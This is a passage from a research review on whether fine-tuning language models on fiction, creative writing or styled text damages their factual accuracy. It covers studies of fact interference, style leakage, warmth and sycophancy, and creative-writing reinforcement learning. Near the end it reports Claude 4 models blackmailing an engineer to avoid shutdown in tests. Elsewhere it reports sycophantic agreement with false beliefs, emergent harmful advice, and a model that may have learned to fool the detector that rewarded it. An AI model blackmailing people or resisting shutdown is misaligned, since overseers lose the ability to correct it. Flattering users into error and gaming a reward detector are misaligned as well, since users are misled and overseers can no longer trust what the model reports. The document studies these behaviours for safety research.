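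Training on harmless content can also cause some emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found this when they trained models to express odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. Surreal answers are similarly odd and harmless, but a person who asks for surreal writing expects oddity, whereas Tan and colleagues' prompts simply asked about preferences.

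None of these experiments trained a model on fiction that users had asked for and then counted its factual errors. Still, their results make it likely that a clear request for fiction reduces spillover into factual answers, and they suggest checking for any remaining spillover with prompts that resemble the training data.

### Interference with stored facts

A model could learn exactly when to write fiction and still get facts wrong if the training damaged its stored knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of damage using simple questions and answers, such as the capital of a country. They sorted the questions by whether a model always or never answered them correctly. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, and tested it on other known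 facts held out of the training.

Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93 per cent as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Training only on known facts produced no such fall, so fine-tuning by itself was not the cause.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the damage from training on new facts. First, training might teach the model to answer whether or not it knows the facts, which they call behaviour cloning. If so, any unknown facts should do similar damage. Second, the model might be running out of room, and then the damage should depend mainly on the number of new facts. Third, new facts might interfere with stored facts that have similar internal representations.

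To separate these explanations, the team trained the model to assign invented places to real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random codes, it fell by no more than 4 points, however many there were. At 10,000 facts, names that were part word and part code caused intermediate losses, and the loss rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities. Neither behaviour cloning nor lack of room predicts this ordering.

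A simple model of memory accounts for it. Suppose the model represents each place by a list of numbers, k, and uses k to look up the country. When it learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for Greece as the answer for Milan changes by

learning rate × c × (k for Bergadena · k for Milan)

Here c depends only on the answers, and the last term measures how much the two representations overlap. A large overlap pushes Milan towards Greece. One such push rarely matters, but thousands can overturn a correct answer, especially if the model had little confidence in it.

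Kaplan and colleagues also tested two remedies. Self-distillation keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalises the new version when its predicted probabilities move away from the copy's. This cut the loss on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost all the new facts. The second remedy trains only the attention layers, which carry information between words, and freezes the layers that store much of the factual knowledge. The model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, which would suit a developer who wants to change only the model's style. LoRA at various ranks gave little protection, which is another reason to doubt that it keeps PIP's factual knowledge intact.

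The team repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that teaches facts only incidentally. The highest accuracy on held-out facts in any run was 0.869.

| Training on Alpaca | Final accuracy on held-out facts | Answers preferred by a judging model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.795 | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 0.852 | 52.3% |
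| Attention layers only | 0.860 | 47.2% |

Ordinary SFT ended 7.4 points below peak accuracy but only about 2.5 points below the accuracy before training, so most of the fall undid an early gain. Both remedies kept most of that gain.

It is uncertain whether fiction interferes in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues taught their invented places through plain questions and answers, the same format as the test. A model may represent Bergadena quite differently in a fairy tale than in a quiz, so that the representation overlaps less with that of Milan. If fiction does interfere, a realistic novel with plausible towns and people should cause more factual errors than a dream about singing stars, and the errors should cluster around real things that resemble the invented ones. PIP-One's stock phrases contain little that could compete with a stored fact. Kaplan and colleagues also note that some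 facts lost to interference may still be in the model and only harder to retrieve.

False content may not be the main danger. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to write biographies. When the model was trained on Wikipedia text, reference documents supported 54.9 per cent of its later claims about other people. When it was trained on its own text, after a truth probe had removed doubtful claims, the figure was 76.6 per cent, even though that text contained more errors than Wikipedia's. Both versions wrote answers of similar length and declined to answer about equally often. All the training text was presented as fact, so the result doesn't carry over directly to stories, but it suggests that fiction close to what a model would already write may disturb its factual answers less than unfamiliar fiction.

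## Does a trained tone or style stay in the setting it was trained for?

Training on fiction could make a model's factual answers worse even if its stored facts survive. The trained style would have to spread beyond the setting it was trained for and then make factual answers less accurate. Two accounts published on 29 April 2026 each address one of these steps. OpenAI described how a tendency to use goblin metaphors had spread from one optional personality to the rest of ChatGPT. Three researchers at the University of Oxford reported that models trained to sound warm got more facts wrong. Neither group trained a model on fiction, so both results are only indirect evidence of its effects.

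### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

ChatGPT's optional personalities work through a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. In the prompt for the "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI told the model to be a playful mentor who was keen on truth and the scientific method and would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train its models in this personality, rewarding answers that fit it.

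OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

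Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the figures down by personality. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. That works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The request for playful language explains part of this gap. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared answers the model had written during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The Nerdy reward tended to give answers with those words higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had intended the reward to encourage a playful style, and creature metaphors happened to score well.

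OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but over the course of training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. As a hypothetical example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins had risen from 1 to 3 per cent, the share of other answers mentioning them might have risen from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent. Mentions would have tripled in both cases, but would still be far more common under the Nerdy prompt.

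The toy model of the leak predicts this pattern if training mostly changes the shared term, *a*. When a behaviour is rare, raising *a* multiplies its rate by about the same factor on every kind of prompt. OpenAI's result therefore suggests that much of the learning went into something that Nerdy and ordinary answers share.

The habit could also spread through reused training data. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers as SFT targets, and a model trained on them learns the habit too. If those answers are added without the Nerdy prompt, the new data doesn't link the habit to that prompt. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs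 were justified.

OpenAI does not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, or one with the reward but without the reused answers. Its evidence therefore shows that the habit spread, but not how much the reward and the reused answers each contributed.

### A smaller version of the leak

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the leak under controlled conditions. They gave a model the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an instruction to mention a goblin in every answer, then had it answer thousands of ordinary requests. They fine-tuned small models on these answers, using a different system prompt for each run, and counted how often the models mentioned goblins under the training prompt and under other prompts.

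How far the trained style spread to other prompts depended heavily on the prompt used in training. A Qwen model with four billion weights, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of its answers under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under other prompts. When trained under more distinctive characters, it mentioned them in an average of 63.8 per cent of answers under the training prompt and 0.4 per cent under others.

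Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default character that influences the model's answers under every prompt. In their account, training under a prompt close to the default changes that character, while training under an unusual prompt mostly changes how the model responds to that prompt. To test the idea, they measured, before any fine-tuning, how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. Across four trained behaviours, including mentioning goblins and flattery, habits learned under more distant prompts tended to spread less to other prompts. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for a Llama model with eight billion weights.

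The model's training history may explain why this result differs from OpenAI's experience. The first line of the Nerdy prompt was one of the distinctive prompts, and the goblin habit the model learned under it was mostly confined to that prompt. In another experiment, the team first trained the Qwen model on goblin answers with no system prompt, then trained it again under a distinctive character. Goblins then appeared in 72.8 per cent of answers under that character. Under other prompts they appeared in 68.0 per cent, up from 46.4 per cent after the first stage alone, so the second stage had spread the habit well beyond its own prompt.

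OpenAI's models may have had a similar history if their training data already included answers from earlier, goblin-prone models. But they are far larger than the models in Zhao and colleagues' small experiment, and OpenAI used RL while Zhao and colleagues used SFT, so the experiment can suggest this explanation but not confirm it.

In one training example, the style comes close to affecting a factual answer. A user asks what time it is in Perth, and the target answer cites goblin wisdom that "the time is never quite what it seems". Zhao and colleagues counted only mentions of goblins, so their results don't show whether the trained models answered such questions less accurately.

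### The fixes, and what they leave open

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. When employees tried the new model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they noticed at once that it often mentioned goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who like the goblins.

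Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which had produced two-thirds of them. But GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. So removing the setting in which a habit arose does not necessarily remove the habit from later models. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after it changed the reward and data, so it is unclear how well those fixes worked.

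An instruction can also fail to override what a model has learned. Zhao and colleagues trained the Qwen model to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt that told it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2 per cent of them, whereas the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

The goblin case is an example of style leakage. OpenAI did not report a loss of factual accuracy, but it did not describe a test for one either. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) review research on models' stock phrases and flattery, and similarly distinguish style from accuracy. They argue that counting phrases measures the surface of the language, while finding out whether a model supports false beliefs requires checking which claims it endorsed.

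That second kind of check is harder to automate. *the goblins are the paperclips*, a forum essay from May 2026, points out that OpenAI could find this leak by searching for a single noun. The essay guesses that many subtler leaks go unnoticed, which is plausible, but it gives no count. A storytelling model that started answering factual questions with fables might not use any one word more often, so a word search could miss it.

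### What happened when researchers trained models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested directly for false answers in the Oxford study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They tried to change a model's tone without changing the content of its training answers. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT, and balanced them between factual, creative, technical and other requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user, and told it to preserve each reply's exact meaning and factual accuracy.

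The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the warm replies: Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. They tested each model after two passes through the data, when its warmth had begun to level off.

Every model except GPT-4o was trained using LoRA with a rank of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00001, which is also PIP's learning rate. Two passes through the data took at most about 460 updates, fewer than PIP needs for one pass through its own. If this training caused the errors that followed, PIP's low learning rate is less reassuring than it seemed.

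The models answered questions from four tests in their own words, as they would in a chat. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its marks with human judgements. Error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across the tests before the training, and were higher on all four afterwards.

| Test | Type of question | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as everyday queries | 8.6 points |
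| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt people into false answers | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Questions that test resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues put the average rise at 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. Their abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for any of the four tests on plain questions.

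One question was whether Adolf Hitler had escaped from Berlin to Argentina in 1945. According to *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, the University of Oxford's summary of the study, the original model replied that he had killed himself in his bunker. The warm model began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", and then said that many people believed in the escape and that declassified American documents supported the idea.

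The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and narrowed to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

In other versions, users stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. All the models made more mistakes on these questions, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. This tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right is usually called sycophancy. The gap was 12.1 points when a question included both a false belief and an emotional remark, and 6.8 points when it had neither.

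Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The one exception was the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Most of the models therefore seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

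### Why the cold models matter

Something other than warmth might have caused the rise in errors after warmth training. Training a newer model on a few thousand replies from an old version of ChatGPT might make it less accurate, whatever the replies' tone. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). If the conversations or the training procedure had caused the rise in errors, the cold models should have got worse too.

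The cold models mostly did not make more errors than the original models. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79 per cent of the comparisons. The warm models wrote somewhat shorter answers, but this explained little of their average rise in errors, which was 7.43 points before adjusting for length and 6.99 points after.

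The comparison between warm and cold models has weaknesses. The cold replies were also more direct and concise than the warm ones, which might improve accuracy enough to hide damage from the training itself. For GPT-4o, the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version, so the two versions did not receive equally strong training. The study also had no models trained on the original ShareGPT replies with their tone unchanged.

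Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt a larger version of the ShareGPT dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm versions of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Before training | After original replies | After warm replies |
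|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen3 8B | TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 |

Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones. On TruthfulQA, the warm models did at least as well as those trained on the original replies. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen each lost four more points with warm training, but the DeepSeek model lost far more with the original replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the mismatch between ShareGPT's long conversations and the short questions in the tests.

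That is a serious objection, but it does not refute the Oxford result. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, which gave the training more opportunity to do general damage. All their models were small, and in the Oxford study only the smallest model lost general knowledge. They also ran TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, a format in which the Oxford models had shown little loss. Finally, a mismatch between conversations and tests would not explain why the cold models did so well after training on the same conversations as the warm ones.

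Other results from Shi and colleagues support the idea that warmth reduces accuracy. When a system prompt asked GPT-4o-mini for warmth in every answer, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent. This involved no training, so the ShareGPT conversations could not have caused the drop. The model got its best TriviaQA score with a prompt that asked for warmth only in response to emotional content. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found that warm system prompts reduced accuracy, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than those from training.

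In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the three models on warm answers to questions much like those in the tests. Scores on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA stayed within three points of the originals. But honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states otherwise. When the tone of the training answers varied with the subject, the scores fell by only 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. The test has just 125 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a model can keep its factual knowledge but become more likely to contradict it under pressure.

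Based on the two studies, warmth can probably reduce accuracy, but the size of the effect is uncertain, especially in small models.

All five models in the Oxford study date from 2024. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt that put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them fail more often to acknowledge users' feelings properly. So even in current models, an instruction about accuracy can also change how they treat the user.

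### Does the same cost apply to fiction?

Warmth may reduce accuracy because it encourages agreement. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this association from human writing. They add that people who rate models' answers may prefer a warm answer to a correct one. The wider accuracy gaps for sad users and users with false beliefs fit this account.

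Metaphor doesn't create this conflict. A model can call a supernova a star's last song without agreeing with a user, and it can explain the explosion correctly without spoiling the image. If all the extra errors in the warmth study came from agreeing with users, we could learn little from it about models trained on fiction.

But the warm models' error rate was also 6.8 points higher when users expressed no belief and no emotion. Some of those questions, such as the one about Hitler, contain a false suggestion that a model could go along with. Errors also rose on ordinary trivia questions, which usually contain no such suggestion.

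The rewriting might be part of the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of the 3,667 warm replies with the originals. If GPT-4o had introduced a mistake into 3 per cent of the replies, a random sample of 50 would have more than a one-in-five chance of containing no mistakes. A warm style might also make an interesting falsehood more likely than a dull correction. The answer about Hitler opens like a story, and a model trained on fiction could make the same mistake even if it had no tendency to please users. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

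Two differences in the training data affect the risk to factual answers in opposite ways. Ibrahim and colleagues included factual requests in their training data, so their models learned to be warm when answering factual questions. A model that learns fiction only from creative requests would have to carry the habit over to factual questions by itself, so its factual answers are less likely to be affected. But the warm replies were supposed to keep every fact in the originals, whereas PIP's training answers often explain nothing. If that habit did carry over to factual questions, it could do more harm than a warm tone.

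Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a trained style would spread most easily from training under a general-purpose assistant prompt. However, they varied only the system prompt, and users normally ask for a story in an ordinary message. Their results don't show whether a style trained on such requests would stay as closely tied to them as it did to a distinctive system prompt.

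## Does training on stories and poetry change answers to other questions?

A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model, one on fiction and one on plain prose but otherwise identically, and count each one's false answers to factual questions. Several experiments trained models on creative writing, poems or stories, which makes them closer to this test than the work on goblins and warmth. Each lacks part of the test, usually the plain-prose control or the count of false answers.

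### A model rewarded only for its writing

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, came closest to answering this question. The Huawei team wanted a model that writes imaginatively but invents nothing when it summarises a document. To see how the two goals affect each other, they used reinforcement learning to train several versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. They trained one version only on 3,000 creative-writing requests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. A second model compared each draft with a reference answer and scored it for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and novelty, but not for accuracy.

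The team then gave every version two tasks unrelated to fiction, summarising 831 documents and answering 2,556 questions from supplied texts. A detector the team had trained counted a response as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the supplied text. The creative-writing and general scores in the table come from Arena-Hard, a public set of difficult requests, and higher scores are better.

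| Version of Qwen3-4B | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers | Creative-writing score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Rewarded for faithfulness only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Rewarded for writing only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Rewarded for the average of both | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

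The writing-only version put unsupported material into 202 of the 831 summaries, compared with 61 before training. Its training included no summaries, so the effect spread from one kind of request to another. But hallucinated answers to questions fell from 84 to 68, a change small enough to be chance, and the general score barely changed.

Length may explain part of the difference between the two tasks. The writing-only version's summaries grew steadily longer during training, and a longer summary gives a model more chances to hallucinate. If each stretch of text as long as an original summary carries the same 7.34 per cent risk, a summary k times as long has a risk of 1 − 0.9266ᵏ. This reaches 24.31 per cent when k is about 3.7, so length alone could account for the whole rise if the summaries grew that much. Yu and colleagues plot the growth in length but do not adjust the hallucination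 rates for it.

*RLMR* (2025) reports a similar growth in answer length for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. When the researchers rewarded only the quality of its writing, its answers grew to an average of more than 1,400 words or word fragments, and its score on a test of following complicated instructions fell from 74.78 to 68.42 per cent. The paper attributes the drop to the longer answers, since a model that writes too much will miss word limits and required formats. It reports no test of factual accuracy.

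The Huawei detector also tested only whether statements were supported by the supplied text, not whether they were true. If an article describes the Crab Nebula and a summary adds that Chinese astronomers saw the explosion in 1054, the detector should flag the addition, even though it is correct. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the supplied text is the reference world for this test. A model could become less faithful to documents and still correctly explain what a supernova is. The result therefore makes it plausible that creative training reduces a model's faithfulness to its sources, but it provides little evidence about the effect on facts the model recalls from memory.

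The writing-only version also had no matched control. Another copy of Qwen3-4B rewarded the same way for clear essays or business letters might have produced longer, less faithful summaries too.

### HARPO's gate and the order of training

HARPO is the team's attempt to get the better writing without the inventions. Its reward combines a faithfulness score, H, with a writing score, W:

H = 1 if the detector finds no unsupported text; otherwise H = −(the fraction of the response that is unsupported)

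Reward = H + W if the detector finds no unsupported text; otherwise Reward = H

The second rule is a gate, because the model earns nothing for its writing unless the whole response passes the detector.

Suppose W runs from 0 to 1 and the model writes two summaries of an article about a supernova. One is faithful but dull, with H = 1 and W = 0. The other is vivid, with W = 1, but a tenth of it is invented, so H = −0.1. Averaging H and W gives the dull summary 0.5 and the vivid one 0.45, which is almost a tie, whereas the gate gives them 1 and −0.1.

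HARPO also gradually shifts the training data from creative requests to tasks that require faithfulness. Creative requests make up 95 per cent of the data at the start, about 69 per cent halfway through and 5 per cent at the end. Yu and colleagues expected the model to learn more steadily if it began with open-ended writing. They kept a few creative requests to the end so that the model would not lose its skill at creative writing.

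HARPO hallucinated in fewer summaries and had a much better general score than the version trained on the average of both rewards, but it was slightly worse at creative writing and at answering questions faithfully. Both versions scored far below the writing-only version on creative writing, so avoiding inventions still made the writing less creative.

The order of the data seems to matter at least as much as the gate. When the team mixed creative and faithful tasks at random during training, the model hallucinated in 4.09 per cent of summaries. When they reversed HARPO's order by putting creative writing last, the figure was 9.64 per cent, higher than before any training, although the creative-writing score rose to 34.30 per cent. The random-order figure is no better than the 3.73 per cent from training on the average of both rewards. If the averaged-reward version also trained in random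 order, which is unclear from the paper, the gate may have contributed little.

It is also unclear how the gate handles a request for a story, since the request comes with no source text. If the detector used the prompt as the source, it would count almost every event in the story as unsupported.

HARPO's low hallucination rates also need caution because the same detector was used to reward the model during training and to measure those rates afterwards. The model could therefore have learned to make errors that the detector misses. On a test with human labels, the detector missed 39 per cent of the hallucinated summaries. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem. It affects the writing-only result less, because that version received no reward for avoiding unsupported text. The team also trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary across repeat runs.

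### Poetry before harmful advice

Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, trained models on poems, but they did so to study emergent misalignment. They suspected that metaphors help bad behaviour spread from one subject to another, because a metaphor describes one subject in terms of another. For example, "the foundation of a theory" describes a theory as if it were a building.

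The team first trained Qwen3-32B to predict the text of 42,700 poems. They then fine-tuned it on harmful medical advice and asked it questions about other subjects. For comparison, they gave another model the same medical training without the poems. They repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, using harmful legal advice. The table shows the percentage of answers that a grader rated as seriously harmful.

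| Model | Test questions | Harmful advice only | Poetry, then harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 13.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 24.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 23.8 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | TruthfulQA | 34.5 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Security | 7.0 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Medical | 24.4 | 33.8 |

The TruthfulQA rows measure harm, not truthfulness. An untrained copy of Qwen3-32B graded each answer on a five-step scale of harm, and the table counts the two highest steps, "major" and "critical". An answer stating that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is false but hardly dangerous, so it should get a low grade. The rise from 13.5 to 45.0 per cent therefore means that the model gave more dangerous answers, and the number of false ones could have risen by more or less than that.

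Hu and colleagues show that a model trained on poems was more strongly affected by the harmful advice it was trained on afterwards. Every model in their table was trained on harmful advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the poems alone would have made any answer worse.

The experiments did not include a model trained on the same amount of plain prose before the harmful advice, so the cause could be something other than poetry. Poems are raw text, with no user or assistant turns. Long training on any raw text might weaken the habits a model learned as an assistant and make it easier for harmful advice to change the model. The results were certainly sensitive to how much the model learned from the advice. In a separate series of tests on security questions, Qwen3-32B gave seriously harmful answers 2.27 per cent of the time after one pass through the medical data, 24.5 per cent after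 ten passes and 47.1 per cent after twenty. Ten extra passes therefore raised the rate nearly as much as the poems did, which brought the ten-pass figure to 53.8 per cent.

To find out how much of the effect came from metaphor, the team trained the DeepSeek model on poems with the metaphors masked. On security questions, the rate of harmful answers was 7.0 per cent without poems, 12.9 per cent with masked poems and 16.4 per cent with complete ones. On medical questions, the figures were 24.4, 28.5 and 33.8 per cent. On these figures, the masked words account for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the increase. The rest came from other features of the poems or from the extra training. Masking also damages a poem in ways unrelated to metaphor, and the team did not mask random words for comparison.

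They did make that comparison in another experiment, which involved no poems. They found about 50,000 metaphors in 19,000 harmful medical answers and trained one model on the answers with those metaphors masked. They trained a second model on the same answers with an equal number of randomly chosen words or word fragments masked instead.

| Model | Test questions | Random masking | Metaphors masked |
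|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 28.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 18.3 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Security | 37.0 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Legal | 47.0 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | TruthfulQA | 50.8 | 46.0 |

These figures are again percentages of seriously harmful answers. Masking the metaphors lowered all of them, but only the Qwen model's security and legal results changed by much. The TruthfulQA test used 500 questions, so the differences of 2.6 and 4.8 points could be due to chance.

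Random masking is a weaker control than it seems. Hu and colleagues define metaphor broadly, counting "overwhelming" for a hard task and "valuable" for useful work. Words like these carry much of a sentence's meaning, whereas a random selection includes many words like "the" and "of". Masking the metaphors may therefore have left the model with less of the harmful advice to learn from than random masking did.

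Another of the team's results fits this explanation. They tried to correct a Qwen model that already gave harmful answers by training it on ten examples of good advice. After training with random masking, the model gave answers in the worst category 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 24.5 per cent when the metaphors were masked. Masking metaphors therefore weakened good training as well as bad. Metaphors may help models apply any lesson to new subjects, as the team believes, or the masked words may simply have been the informative ones. A control that masked an equal number of literal nouns, verbs and adjectives could help to separate the two explanations.

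The software that found the metaphors was also unreliable. On a standard test, human annotators had marked only 49 per cent of the words it labelled as metaphors, and it found 45 per cent of the metaphors they had marked.

### What a Reddit control showed

*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of comparison that the poetry experiment lacks. Moltbook is a discussion forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents write nearly all the posts. In its first twelve days, the agents promoted cryptocurrencies, debated whether they were conscious and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Posts like these will probably end up in future models' training data, and the team wanted to know what harm they might do.

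Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 Moltbook posts, which are written by AI agents, and tested it on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. It chose the true answer 36.6 per cent of the time before training and 18.7 per cent after the most intensive training. A control is needed to tell whether the AI-written text caused this drop.

The team then trained the same model, with the same settings, on an equal number of Reddit posts, and its score fell to 21.4 per cent. After the lightest training, the Reddit version scored 20.9 per cent, slightly below the Moltbook version's 23.1. Nearly all of the loss therefore occurred with posts from either site, and Brach and colleagues conclude that it is a general effect of fine-tuning on social media.

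Even that conclusion may be too narrow. Reddit contains jokes, rumours and invented stories as well as sincere answers, so it is not a neutral source. Both sets of posts are also raw text, unlike the dialogues that taught the model to answer questions. Training a third version on encyclopedia articles would show whether the cause was the content of social media or just a lot of raw text. The team tested only one model, using only this test of factual accuracy.

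If a model's TruthfulQA score fell by 15 points after training on fiction, researchers might mistakenly blame the fiction. Training on 232,000 Reddit posts can lower a score by as much.

Training meant to improve accuracy can have a similar effect. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared five methods for making the same original model more factual. Two lowered its TruthfulQA score by about 25 and 18 points, and the other three changed it by no more than two.

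One of the two harmful methods also made the model guess more often. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the original model declined to answer 81 per cent of the time, answered correctly 3 per cent of the time and answered wrongly about 15 per cent of the time. After the training, it declined only 41 per cent of the time, while correct answers rose to 5 per cent and wrong answers to about 53 per cent. Training a model always to produce a story might also make it guess more often, which would increase its false answers even if it had lost no knowledge.

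### Stories about a well-behaved AI

The studies of poems and forum posts measured damage, but Anthropic has used stories to improve a model's behaviour. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in tests that put them in dramatic situations. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that it will be shut down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that the models' training as chat assistants had not prepared them for this kind of task, and that they were treating the prompt as the opening of a drama and behaving like AIs in science fiction.

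If science fiction had taught the models what to expect of an AI, different fiction might change those expectations. The researchers generated clearly fictional stories about AIs that follow the principles in Claude's constitution. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on ordinary chat transcripts so that it would act as an assistant. The resulting model misbehaved less often in the tests than a model that had received only the chat training.

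In a later experiment, researchers added about 12,000 stories to a collection of documents about the constitution. The stories described an AI character's thoughts as well as its actions, and many were about ordinary events, such as a difficult conversation. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the documents alone. At best, training on both lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

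None of the stories was about blackmail, so the models had applied something more general than a plot. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which features of the stories mattered, and they did not report a comparison with stories on neutral subjects. Blackmail also became rarer as they added more documents of other kinds, so some of the benefit may have come from more training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives further evidence that text about AIs can affect a model's behaviour. It compared models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch with different text about AI in their training data. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51 per cent. The test questions covered the same subjects as the added documents, so these figures show less about how far the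 effect spreads.

Anthropic's tests are invented scenes. If a model treats them as the start of a story, training on better-behaved characters may partly have taught it to continue the story differently. The tests also measured conduct, and a model that refuses to blackmail anyone can still get facts wrong, such as the boiling point of a liquid.

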